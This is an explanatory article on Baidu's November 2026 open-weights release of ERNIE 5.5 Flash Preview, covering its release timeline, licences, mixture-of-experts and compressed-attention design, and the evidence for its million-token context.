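# Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview and the release of its weights in November 2026

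## What Baidu released in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Baidu, the company behind China's best-known search engine, published the weights of its language model ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview. Weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run and change the model without its maker's involvement. Baidu put the files on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two websites where developers download AI models, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use. Until then, developers could use the model only by sending text to Qianfan, Baidu's cloud platform, which charged by the amount of text.

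The news first appeared in Chinese, under the model family's Chinese name, 文心 (Wenxin). 爱范儿's *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) was published early that afternoon. 紫牛新闻's *2800 亿参数、140 亿激活，文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* (2026) followed three hours later in almost the same words, so the two probably come from one Baidu text and count as one source. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026), published in English the next morning, gives the same release date and licence.

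### The order of events

The Preview was the second set of ERNIE 5.5 weights Baidu published that month. The first was for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, the half-finished model from which Baidu made the Preview. Baidu's own release page, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), is dated 5 November, and 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026) reported the release that afternoon. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) gives the date as Friday 6 November, which is a day late. Its title calls the release a "reversal" because Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued against open models.

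On 9 November Baidu presented ERNIE Evolve, a system that carries out AI research automatically. 雷峰网's *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌* treats it as the second of three connected moves within a week, an unusual pace for the ERNIE team.

The third came on Wednesday 11 November, when Baidu opened the Preview to developers through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. 钛媒体's *百度文心5.5 Flash Preview发布，总参数2800亿，支持100万token上下文*, a short notice from that day, lists the prices and says that the weights would follow on 25 November. Sun Tianxiang, who heads Baidu's foundation-model research, presented the model on 12 November at Baidu World, the company's yearly conference. He had not spoken for the company in public before. Sun, born in 1997, holds a doctorate from Fudan University and led the work on MOSS, an early Chinese open model similar to ChatGPT. He joined Baidu only in July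 2026, and according to 雷峰网 outsiders were waiting to see what he would produce.

快科技's *2800亿参数 百度文心5.5 Flash Preview发布* (2026) repeated the date of 25 November for the weights, while 雷峰网 had "by 25 November". Baidu published them on 24 November, which was a day early by the first wording and on time by the second. Accounts of the release date differ because Baidu had named the 25th in advance and the English-language press then reported the release on that day. Local Model Watch's *Baidu、280BのMoE言語モデル「ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview」公開* (2026), on a Japanese site about models that people can run themselves, dates one of the two repositories to 23 November, presumably because Baidu set up the download page before it announced anything.

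### The package and its name

ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview has 280 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and uses 14 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It can take into account 1,048,576 (2^20) tokens at once, which most reports round to a million. The parameter count is also rounded. Baidu's collection page on Hugging Face, *ERNIE-5.5-Flash*, lists the files of the Base model, which has the same architecture, at 286 billion parameters.

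The files come in 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit number formats, with the 16-bit version in a separate repository. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, can load them.

The model reads and writes text only. It produces the games, buildings and short films in Baidu's publicity by writing code that other software turns into pictures. TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the model wrote scripts for the design program FreeCAD that turned architectural references into an editable 3D model. In another demonstration, it laid out scenes and camera moves in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and a separate video model rendered the footage.

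"Flash" is a trade label with no technical definition. Developers give it to models in a family that they have built to balance ability, speed and cost rather than to get the highest possible score. 钛媒体's *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview*, a hands-on test from the day of the conference, argues that value for money and efficient execution matter more in such a model than its specifications on paper. A Flash model can still be large. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion in use per token, and is about the same size as Baidu's model.

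The "Preview" suffix marks the version as provisional. Sun told the audience at Baidu World that the name was still rather long and that his team was working to drop the suffix as soon as possible. 钛媒体 concluded from this that a final version was not far off, but the reports of 24 and 25 November do not mention one. Anyone who builds a product on the downloaded Preview can therefore expect a successor, and will have to decide whether to switch to it because the downloaded files do not update automatically.

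### How a language model of this kind works

Suppose a developer wants to change what one function does in a large program, and the program's code repository, the folder with all its source files, is 400,000 tokens long. Before the model can process the code, a tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In code, a token may be a bracket, a keyword or part of a variable's name. For Chinese text, 雷峰网 estimates that a million tokens equal 600,000 to 800,000 characters.

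**Context** is the text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the developer would have to choose which files to send, and might leave out the one file that calls the function in an unexpected way. The Preview can take the whole repository, which leaves about 650,000 tokens for the instruction, the answer, and the results of any tests the model runs or documents it opens. These results add up quickly when a model works on a task for hours, and 钛媒体 considers such tasks the main use of the long context. Even when a text fits in the context, the model may still use it poorly. Baidu pre-trained the Base on stretches of at most 128,000 tokens, and gives a million as the limit for later training and for use.

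The model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 43 **layers** in sequence. Each layer adjusts the list a little. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each entry in its vocabulary, selects one entry as the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reply of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 rounds, unless the model can produce several tokens per round.

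A layer has two parts. The first is **attention**, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In its ordinary form the layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and uses these shares to mix the values:

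output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. If the current token is the function's name in the last file of the repository, the tokens where the first file defines the function can in principle receive large shares however far back they are, and their content then enters the result.

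The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a **KV cache** (key-value cache) instead of recomputing them each round. In ordinary attention, this cache grows in proportion to the context, so 400,000 tokens need four times as much memory as 100,000. The work of first reading the repository grows faster still, because each token has to be compared with every token before it. That makes about 80 billion pairs in each layer for 400,000 tokens, and about 320 billion for 800,000. Few machines could serve a million-token context with ordinary attention, and Baidu does not use it in any of the model's 43 layers.

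The second part of a layer processes each token separately. In a conventional "dense" model, this part is one large network, and every token passes through all of it. The Preview has such a network only in its first layer. The other 42 layers use a **mixture of experts**, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each of these layers has 512 experts, and a routing component scores them and sends each token to ten. One further expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only 14 billion parameters for each token, a twentieth of the total. These are called its **active parameters**.

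This saves computation but not storage. The next token may go to ten different experts, so all 280 billion parameters must always be available. 雷峰网 compares them to a standing stock from which each token draws a small part. A developer who runs the model therefore gets roughly the speed of a much smaller one but needs the memory of a large one.

The memory needed to hold the weights depends on their **number format**. BF16 stores each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 280 billion parameters fill about 560 gigabytes. FP8 uses 8 bits and halves that. MXFP4 uses about 4 bits. Since 4 bits can represent only 16 values, the format divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a shared scale factor, which the computer multiplies back in when it uses the weights. Each reduction in bits loses some precision. In the Preview, Baidu uses the 4-bit format for the experts, which contain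 most of the parameters.

### From the Base to the Preview

All these numbers start out random, and training sets their values in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which for ERNIE 5.5 Flash came to 33.5 trillion tokens. The result is a **base model**, which has learned a great deal about language and code but only continues the text it is given. If it receives the repository and the sentence "Change this function so that it accepts a list", it may well write a second request in the same style, because one request often follows another in its training data.

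**Post-training** is the later training that turns a base model into a usable assistant or agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps). The Preview is the first post-trained version of ERNIE 5.5 Flash. It has the same architecture and tokenizer as the Base, and TechNode reports that its post-training focused on coding, agent tasks and office tasks.

The Base is for people who want to do the second stage of training themselves, so most users have no reason to download it. Baidu writes that it took the Base weights at the end of pre-training so that others can adapt them to a field such as law or medicine, or compare training methods from an identical starting point. People who start from the Base don't have to pay for pre-training, which is the most expensive part of the work.

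### Open weights and open source

According to the Chinese reports of 24 November, Baidu made the Preview 开源, "open source". For ordinary software, this means that the programmers publish the source code, the text they wrote, and allow anyone to use, study, change and share the program. A model's weights are billions of numbers produced by running training code on training data, so they are not source code in this sense. The weights file contains no record of the documents used in training.

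**Open weights** is the more exact term for Baidu's release. It means that the weights are available to download, and implies nothing about the training data or training code. 爱范儿 lists the weights and resources for running and adapting the model, but doesn't mention the training data or training code. With the weights alone, the developer in the example can run the model on a company's own machines, without sending the repository outside the company, and can train it further on the company's code. The developer could not repeat Baidu's pre-training or look up whether it included a particular text.

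The two November releases also differ in their licences. Baidu released the Preview's weights under Apache 2.0, a recognised open-source licence, but released the Base under terms it wrote itself. TrustList's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), an entry in a software directory, gives the name of these terms as the ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base Model License Agreement v1.0 and advises companies to read them before commercial use. ChinaTechNews was therefore wrong about the licence, as well as the day, when it wrote that the Base had come out "under an open-source license".

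## How the model handles a million tokens

With ordinary attention, both the KV cache and the number of comparisons between tokens become very large at a million tokens. Baidu reduced both in ERNIE 5.5 Flash by having most layers use a compressed record of distant text. A few layers keep every token so that the model can still retrieve exact details.

### What a long context costs

A layer runs attention in many parallel **heads**, each with its own queries. ERNIE 5.5 Flash has 64 heads per layer. In one common arrangement, grouped-query attention, all the heads of a layer share eight sets of keys and values. *Virtual Head Attention* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Baidu and Peking University, puts the cache for this arrangement at 4 kilobytes per token in each layer. With 43 such layers and 1,048,576 tokens, the cache for a single conversation would fill about 185 gigabytes.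 Everyone who uses a machine shares the same copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, so long contexts limit how many people the machine can serve at once.

A large cache also slows the answer. To produce each token, ordinary attention has to read the keys and values of all earlier tokens in every layer, and moving this data from memory to the processor usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A machine that reads four terabytes per second would take almost a twentieth of a second per token to read a cache of 185 gigabytes.

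The number of comparisons needed to read the prompt grows even faster than the cache. A context of 1,048,576 tokens takes 64 times as many as one of 131,072 (128K). Designers can fairly easily reduce either the cache or the computation if they accept more of the other or a worse model. Ding and colleagues call this an "impossible triangle" of cache size, computation and quality. When they cut the sets of keys and values from eight to two in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the cache shrank to a quarter of its size and average accuracy fell from 54.1% to 53.1%. Another method kept the accuracy with the same small cache, but needed about 50% more computation for training and for reading the prompt.

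### Two kinds of layer

Baidu argues that a compressed version of the earlier text is enough for most layers, so only one layer in seven keeps every token. According to 智东西, six of the 43 layers keep every token and the other 37 compress the text.

The six full-context layers use **Multi-head Latent Attention** (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each token, an MLA layer stores one short list of numbers, from which all the heads can derive their own keys and values. In the models that Ding and colleagues trained for comparison, the list took up 1.12 kilobytes per token in each layer, instead of 4. Each token still has its own list, so the layer can draw on one particular token 900,000 positions back.

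The other 37 layers use **Heavily Compressed Attention** (HCA). An HCA layer merges every 128 tokens into a single cached entry, and each new token draws on all of these entries. In program code, 128 tokens are perhaps a dozen lines. One entry may well record that those lines convert a date, but it can hardly preserve the spelling of every variable. The layer also keeps a short window of the most recent tokens uncompressed, because exact wording matters most there. At the full context length, a new token draws on 8,192 compressed entries and this window, instead of more than a million separate tokens.

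Suppose the model is writing a call to a function defined in another file 300,000 tokens earlier. The HCA layers can supply the general purpose of that file. To get the parameters in the right order, the model needs an MLA layer, which can copy information from the exact tokens of the definition into the list of 4,096 numbers that represents the current token. All later layers work with that list and don't have to look up the definition again, which is why a few full-context layers can be enough. But if one look-up depends on the result of another, the second must happen in a later MLA layer, and there are only six. A model that writes out its reasoning can get around this limit, because each new token passes through all six again.

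### How the indexer limits the computation

If the six MLA layers used ordinary attention, they would account for most of the attention computation in a long context. Each of their heads would make about a million comparisons for the last token, while a head in an HCA layer makes a little over 8,000. Baidu therefore uses DSA, a form of sparse attention, in the MLA layers.

A small component called the **indexer** first gives every earlier position a rough score for the current token. The layer then takes the *k* positions with the highest scores and runs the full attention calculation on those alone. If *S* is the set of selected positions, the formula from the previous section becomes:

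output = Σᵢ∈S aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ∈S exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Since *k* is fixed, this calculation takes as much computation at a million tokens as at 100,000. If *k* were 2,048, for example, the layer would use one position in 512 at the full context length. The indexer's work still grows with the length of the text, because it scores every earlier position, but it needs far less computation per position than attention does.

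The indexer reduces how much of the cache the machine has to read for each new token, which helps with speed. It doesn't make the cache smaller, because an MLA layer has to keep every position in case the indexer skips it for one token and selects it for the next.

The indexer can miss a relevant token, and a token it doesn't select has no influence on the layer's output. Baidu reports that the layers with DSA matched ordinary attention in pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and trained substantially faster. The matching loss is reassuring about the model's general quality, but loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens depend mainly on nearby text, so it would hardly change if the indexer occasionally failed to find one distant fact.

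Retrieval tests are a better check, and there is at least an encouraging result from GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model that also uses DSA. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Long-context Language Modeling on Composite Suite* lists GLM-5 at 97.7 on RULER, a set of artificial tests that mostly ask a model to find facts planted in long texts.

### Counting the cache

Each MLA layer stores one entry per token, while each HCA layer stores one entry per 128 tokens. For a full context of 1,048,576 tokens, each HCA layer therefore stores 8,192 entries.

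| Layers | Entries per 128 tokens | Entries at 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 MLA layers | 768 | 6,291,456 |
| 37 HCA layers | 37 | 303,104 |
| All 43 layers of ERNIE 5.5 Flash | 805 | 6,594,560 |
| For comparison: 43 layers that keep every token | 5,504 | 45,088,768 |

ERNIE 5.5 Flash therefore needs about 6.6 million cache entries, while a model that kept every token in every layer would need 45.1 million. The cache still grows in proportion to the text, but more slowly, so a million tokens take as many entries as about 153,000 tokens would in the comparison model. The count leaves out whatever the indexer stores for its scores, as well as the windows of recent tokens. These windows stay the same size however long the text is, and even a window of 1,000 tokens in each HCA layer would add only 37,000 entries.

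An MLA entry and an HCA entry differ in size, so these numbers are not a ratio of bytes. If ERNIE's MLA entries are as large as those in the models of Ding and colleagues, the six MLA layers would take roughly 7 gigabytes for a full context. The HCA layers would add little, since they hold less than 5% of the entries. The true figure may be higher, but it should be far below the 185 gigabytes of the conventional arrangement. This memory is in addition to the weights, which take 200 gigabytes in the 4-bit version, according to vLLM's page of set-up recipes, *Ernie (Baidu)*.

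Several competing models use the same idea. MiMo-V2.5, a model of similar size from the electronics company Xiaomi, combines full-context layers with layers limited to a window of recent tokens. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Inference Full-Link Optimization* puts MiMo's cache at about a seventh of what full attention would need. ERNIE keeps a similar fraction of entries, but its HCA layers have a coarse record of the whole text, while MiMo's window layers have no direct access to earlier tokens. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash* describes a third design, in a model with 18 billion active parameters and a context of a million tokens. The model combines sparse MLA layers with KDA, a kind of attention that keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache.

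Because the MLA layers account for 95% of ERNIE's entries, Baidu's main decision was whether to use that memory for them or for Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), which merges every four tokens into one entry and reads only selected entries. Six MLA layers store as many entries as 24 CSA layers, so Baidu had to choose between exact access in a few layers and slightly less precise access in many.

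Baidu writes that HCA with MLA did better than HCA with CSA in pre-training comparisons at a similar cache budget. The statement doesn't include scores, the sizes of the models or the lengths of the texts. 智东西 repeats the result, also without figures. The finding is plausible, and Baidu had good reason to test it carefully before a training run of 33.5 trillion tokens, but outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the advantage was large or held for very long texts.

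### Changes inside the attention layers

Baidu also changed how the heads work within a layer, including their width, which is the length *d* of the query and key lists. Wider heads can make finer distinctions, but the work for each comparison grows with the width. The HCA layers have few entries to compare, so Baidu gives them heads 512 numbers wide, while heads in the MLA layers are 256 wide. At the full context length, a head in an HCA layer multiplies about 4 million pairs of numbers to score the compressed entries for one new token. An MLA head without the indexer would multiply about 268 million, even at half the width.

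Another change is the **low-rank gate**. A gate is a set of multipliers, calculated for each token using learned weights, that strengthen or weaken parts of the attention output. Earlier work found that gates improve quality and make training more stable. A model normally calculates the gate from the token's full list of 4,096 numbers. ERNIE instead uses a compressed form of the query that each attention layer already computes. It is a quarter as long, so the gate needs 75% fewer weights.

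The smaller gate saves many weights because the heads are so wide. The 64 heads of an HCA layer together produce 32,768 numbers per token. If the gate has a multiplier for each number, the full version would need 134 million weights in every HCA layer, and the reduced version would need 34 million. Baidu says the smaller gate also performed better in its experiments, but its description gives no figures for this.

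#### Mixing the heads

The last change comes from the paper on **Virtual Head Attention** (VHA). In ordinary attention, each head calculates its output without any information from the others, and the layer combines the outputs only at the end. VHA adds a step in which the heads exchange information:

Y′ = (I + BAᵀ)Y

*Y* contains the outputs of all the heads, one row per head. The identity matrix *I* passes each row on unchanged. *Aᵀ* condenses the rows into a small number *r* of blends, and *B* adds these blends back to the heads in learned proportions. With 64 heads, a full mixing matrix would have 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. With *r* = 8, *A* and *B* have 1,024 in total. *B* starts as all zeros, so the step changes nothing at the beginning of training, and the model gradually learns how much to mix.

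The step is mathematically redundant. The layer also multiplies the combined output by another matrix, and one can fold the mixing into that matrix after training without changing any result. A model without the step could in principle reach the same answers. Ding and colleagues say the step helps because training with separate matrices leads to better weights.

In their models, the extra step disappears after training. In ERNIE 5.5 Flash, Baidu says the step is part of the attention program and adds negligible overhead. Presumably Baidu can't merge it into the final matrix because the gate, which changes with every token, comes between the mixing and that matrix.

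Keeping *r* small seems to help accuracy slightly. In the model with 1.7 billion parameters, average accuracy was 54.50% with *r* = 4, 54.24% with *r* = 32 and 54.15% with *r* = 128, although the larger values fitted the training data better. That model has only 16 heads, so any *r* of 16 or more allows every possible mixture, and the comparison is between restricted and unrestricted mixing.

The full VHA method has a second part, which ERNIE may not use. It halves the number of stored query heads, cuts the sets of keys and values to two, and makes up for the loss by multiplying the queries by another learned matrix for each set. Baidu mentions only the mixing step after attention in describing ERNIE 5.5 Flash. The paper's headline results are for both parts together, in models with grouped-query attention, so they are weak evidence of how much VHA adds to ERNIE.

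Ding and colleagues' experiments with the corrections switched on and off are more useful here. Reducing the heads as VHA does, but without either correction, lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average from 54.09% to 52.38%. The mixing step alone brought it back to 53.95%, and both corrections together raised it to 54.50%. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the mixing step alone beat the standard arrangement, by 57.22% to 56.90%. These gains are modest, but the mixing step adds almost no overhead.

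The paper reports a larger advantage for VHA on long texts. The researchers trained two versions of a 10-billion-parameter model, one with VHA in the full-context layers and one with grouped-query attention, and tested them on texts of 8K to 128K tokens. The VHA version averaged 84.4 on RULER and the grouped-query version 73.0. About half of this gap comes from one of RULER's 13 tasks, in which the model has to follow a chain of variables that refer to one another. At 128K tokens, the VHA version scored 83.0 on that task and the grouped-query version 3.0. Following such chains is useful for work on code, but the grouped-query version's almost complete failure at it inflates the average difference.

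Other tests in the paper gave mixed results at 128K. VHA scored 24.2 to the standard version's 18.9 on LongBench-v2 and 38.2 to 31.1 on BABILong, and the two were nearly tied on InfiniteBench. The standard version did better at learning from examples in the prompt. The largest model in the study had 30 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, a small fraction of ERNIE's. None of the tests went beyond 128K.

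### From 128K to a million

The million-token window is eight times as long as the longest text in ERNIE's pre-training, which raises the question of how well the model works near the end of it. Attention depends on how a model encodes token positions, and a model trained only on shorter distances between tokens may handle longer ones badly.

Developers usually extend the context in stages for this reason. For the long-context comparison in the VHA paper, Ding and colleagues first trained on 8K-token texts, then on 100 billion tokens at 32K and another 100 billion at 128K, adjusting the position encoding each time.

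The Base has had only pre-training, so none of its training texts were longer than 128K tokens. When Baidu says the model "supports" a million tokens for fine-tuning and use, it means that the model can accept a text of that length and that others can train it on such texts. The Preview had further training, which may have included longer texts. Reports of its release describe the types of task in that training but not the lengths of the texts.

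The design gives some reason for optimism. An HCA layer compresses 128K tokens into 1,024 entries and a million tokens into 8,192, which is still far fewer than ordinary attention would process. Handling a million tokens is harder for the MLA layers, because their indexer has to pick the same number of positions from eight times as many candidates, and many passages in a long code repository look alike.

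Baidu has claimed good long-context results for the Base model. 凤凰网科技's *百度发布最新模型文心5.5 Flash Base* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model leads others of its size in several areas, including long context. 智东西 mentions good results on six long-context benchmarks despite the model's few MLA layers. Neither article gives the scores in its text.

智东西 also reports that the pre-training data included artificial exercises modelled on MRCR, a test in which the model must reproduce one particular item from several very similar ones in a long conversation. If any of the six benchmarks is of this kind, a good score on it partly reflects practice.

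The Preview scored 79.0 on version 1.1 of AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, according to the model card figures that Local Model Watch reproduces. In the same table, Tencent's Hy4 scored 80.0, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 77.3, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has two scores, 82.7 and 80.7. Presumably one of these is DeepSeek's own and the other is from a test by Baidu. The Preview is thus level with its competitors and slightly behind the best of them.

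AA-LCR is a demanding test because the answers depend on information from several places. The Wizwand page that lists GLM-5 at 97.7 on RULER has it at only 66.2 on AA-LCR, so a model can be nearly perfect at finding planted facts and still fail a third of the time when it has to reason with what it finds. (The page doesn't specify the version of AA-LCR, so the 66.2 isn't directly comparable with the Preview's 79.0.)

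When Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, introduced the AA-LCR test in 2025, the documents for each question totaled roughly 100,000 tokens. Unless version 1.1 of the test is very different, the Preview's score of 79.0 covers only texts that fill about a tenth of its window and are no longer than those in its pre-training.

A good result at that length is weak evidence for a million tokens. Wizwand's *Long-context Evaluation on RULER ultra-long context official (Context Length Sweep)* lists scores for four older open models at several lengths:

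| Model | 128K tokens | 512K tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 96.0 | 86.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.9 | 90.9 | 84.5 |
| MiniCPM-SALA (9B) | 89.4 | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 89.1 | 78.4 | 72.8 |

All four models score lower on RULER at a million tokens than at 128K, but the size of the drop varies widely. MiniCPM-SALA loses only three points and moves from third place to first, while Qwen3-Next loses almost 16. The scores at 128K therefore don't predict the order at a million tokens. RULER mostly tests retrieval, so the losses may be greater on tasks that require reasoning.

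Some developers publish a result at their model's full context length. DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives a score of 83.5 on a million-token version of MRCR, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models. Local Model Watch reproduces 13 of the 20 results on Baidu's model card for the Preview, and only one of those 13, AA-LCR, is designed to test long inputs.

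A developer who gives the Preview a code repository of 400,000 tokens would be using it at three times the length of its pre-training texts and about four times the length of the AA-LCR documents. A sensible first test is to ask questions about the repository with known answers, placing the relevant file at the beginning, in the middle and at the end of the prompt. If the answers get worse when the file is far from the question, a smaller selection of files may work better than the whole repository, even though all of it fits.

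## How the model chooses which experts to use

In 42 of its 43 layers, ERNIE 5.5 Flash passes each token through ten of 512 experts. A component called the **router** selects the ten. There are about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets of ten, and Baidu's researchers concluded that a single router does not choose among them very well.

### What an expert layer contains

A matrix projects the token's list of 4,096 numbers down to 2,048, and the ten experts process this shorter list. The layer adds up their outputs, and another matrix turns the sum back into 4,096 numbers. Researchers call the shorter list a **latent** representation and the design a latent mixture of experts (latent MoE).

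According to 智东西, working on half the numbers roughly halves both the experts' computation and the traffic between processors. Operators usually spread a large model's experts over many processors, so each token's list has to travel to its ten experts and the results have to travel back. The two projection matrices add 16.8 million weights to each layer, which is worthwhile because ten experts working on the full list would use about 126 million more weights per token than ten latent ones.

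The shared expert, which runs for every token, can learn what nearly all tokens need, and this leaves the other 512 freer to specialise.

Baidu gives the inner width of an expert as 2,048. Experts of this kind normally consist of three matrices, so each would have 3 × 2,048 × 2,048 weights, or about 12.6 million of the model's 280 billion parameters.

| Part of the model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
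|---|---:|---:|
| Routed experts in 42 layers | 271 billion (512 per layer) | 5.3 billion (10 per layer) |
| Everything else | about 9 billion | about 9 billion |
| Total | 280 billion | 14 billion |

"Everything else" means attention, the shared experts, the projections, the first layer and the vocabulary tables. Nearly all of these parameters run for every token, so their count should be about the same in both columns. It is about nine billion in each, so the assumption of three matrices is probably right. The router selects little more than a third of the parameters that process a token, but it selects them from 97% of the model's parameters.

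The model has 42 such layers in a row, so an expert whose outputs are too large can disrupt all the layers after it. According to 智东西, Baidu guards against this by rescaling the summed output to a standard size before the layer expands it, and using an activation function called SiTU-GLU inside the experts. Each expert also has a learned multiplier for its output.

### Why a single router can go wrong

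A router has a list of learned numbers *wᵢ* for each expert *i*. It multiplies each number in *wᵢ* by the matching number in *h*, the list that represents the token, and adds the products. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns this sum into a score between 0 and 1. The experts with the highest scores process the token.

Training traces the error in each prediction back to the weights that contributed to it and adjusts them. An expert that did not run learns nothing from that token, and the error does not show whether it would have done better. Suppose that early in training the router sends database queries to expert 17, although expert 300 suits them better. Only expert 17 gets practice on these queries, so it improves and eventually becomes the better of the two at them. Nothing in training then pushes the router to switch, even if expert 300 would have become better still with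 the same practice.

In *Multi-View Latent MoE*, a paper from Baidu's ERNIE team, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2026) write that poor selections "may become self-reinforcing", but they did not follow individual mistakes through training. They measured how well a router's scores match the usefulness of the experts at a given moment. They ran all 256 experts in each layer of a smaller model on a sample of tokens, which would take far too much computation in normal use, and compared the router's ranking of the experts with a ranking by usefulness. The average correlation was 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the worst layer, the 20th of 24, it was 0.06.

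These numbers are very low, but they depend on how usefulness is measured. Zhao and colleagues used the size of an expert's output (its norm, or length as a vector), divided by that expert's average output size. An unusually large output changes the token's list a great deal, but it may change it for the worse. Experts that rarely receive a certain kind of token have also had little training on it, so the size of their output for those tokens may mean little. A more direct test would swap one expert for another and check whether the prediction improves. An earlier method called Autonomy-of-Experts provides some precedent for using size, since it drops the router and selects experts by the size of their internal activations. Still, a correlation of 0.12 could reflect a poor measure of usefulness, a poor router, or both.

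### Adding up the scores of several routers

Baidu's remedy, **Multi-Router**, has several routers score the same experts and adds up their scores:

total score: s̄ᵢ = Σᵣ σ(wᵢ⁽ʳ⁾·h)

selected experts: S = the *k* experts with the highest s̄ᵢ + bᵢ

output weight: gᵢ = αᵢ s̄ᵢ / Σⱼ∈S s̄ⱼ

Here *r* indexes the routers and αᵢ is expert *i*'s learned multiplier. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by *gᵢ* and adds the results.

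The balancing bias *bᵢ* keeps tokens evenly spread across the experts. Training lowers an expert's bias a little when that expert receives too many tokens and raises it when it receives too few. The bias affects only which experts are selected. If it also affected the output weights, an expert would count for more in the result merely because it had received too few tokens.

Take two routers, three experts and two places, and leave out the bias and the multipliers:

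| Expert | Router 1 | Router 2 | Sum | Output weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | not selected |

The model selects B because both routers give it a moderate score, and A because router 1 gives it a very high one. Router 2 alone would have selected C and B. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would also have excluded A, because a single low score makes the product low (0.09 for A, against 0.18 for C).

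Now suppose A has been overused and has a bias of −0.15. Its total for selection falls to 0.85, so the model selects C instead. The output weights come from the sums without the bias, so B gets 1.10/2.00 = 0.55 and C gets 0.45.

The order of the operations is essential. If the layer added the routers' results before applying the sigmoid, the sum would be

Σᵣ (wᵢ⁽ʳ⁾·h) = (Σᵣ wᵢ⁽ʳ⁾)·h

which is what a single router with the weights Σᵣ wᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ would compute. The additional routers would add nothing that one router could not learn. Applying the sigmoid first prevents this. Raw results of 4 and 0 have the same sum as 2 and 2, for example, but after the sigmoid the totals are 1.48 and 1.76.

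Several routers are useful only if they differ. Zhao and colleagues start them from different random values and do nothing else to make them differ. In a trained model with two routers, their lists of the top eight experts shared only about two experts on average, and both routers ranked the same expert first for 11% of tokens.

### Giving each expert its own input

The sum discards the routers' individual scores. Scores of 0.4 and 0.1 have the same total as 0.2 and 0.3, although the routers' preferences are opposite. The full method, **Multi-View Latent MoE**, uses the individual scores to give each expert a different input.

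Every router now has its own projection matrix *Pₘ*, which produces its own short version of the token's list, called a view. Each selected expert receives a blend of the views, in proportion to the scores that the routers gave it:

input to expert i = Σₘ aₘ,ᵢ Pₘh, with aₘ,ᵢ = sₘ,ᵢ / Σₙ sₙ,ᵢ

In the example, expert A would receive 90% of the first view and 10% of the second, while expert B would receive half of each. The layer blends the views before sending anything to the experts, so each expert still runs once and the traffic between processors stays the same.

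To test whether a trained model uses these blends, Zhao and colleagues shuffled only the proportions among the eight selected experts in the last layer. This raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 0.0134, while giving every expert an equal proportion raised it by 0.0066. The model clearly depends on the proportions, but the test doesn't measure how much they improve the model, because one trained without them would have learned to work without them. Measuring the improvement requires comparing models trained with and without the proportions.

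### How much the changes help

Zhao and colleagues trained three versions of a 10-billion-parameter model on the same 708 billion tokens. The model uses about 1 billion parameters per token, and each layer selects eight of its 256 routed experts. The nine tests cover school and university exams in English and Chinese, factual knowledge, science and reasoning.

| Version | Mean of nine tests | GPQA | Mean of the other eight | Final training loss |
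|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One router | 33.07 | 30.00 | 33.45 | 2.2562 |
| Two routers | 33.69 | 32.86 | 33.79 | 2.2505 |
| Two routers and blended inputs | 34.25 | 35.60 | 34.08 | 2.2488 |

The two-router version gains 0.62 points and the full method gains 1.18. About half of each gain comes from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and without it the gains shrink to 0.34 and 0.63 points. GPQA offers four answers per question, so guessing gives 25%, and a score of 30% is only slightly better. The researchers trained each version once, with the same random seed, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between otherwise identical runs.

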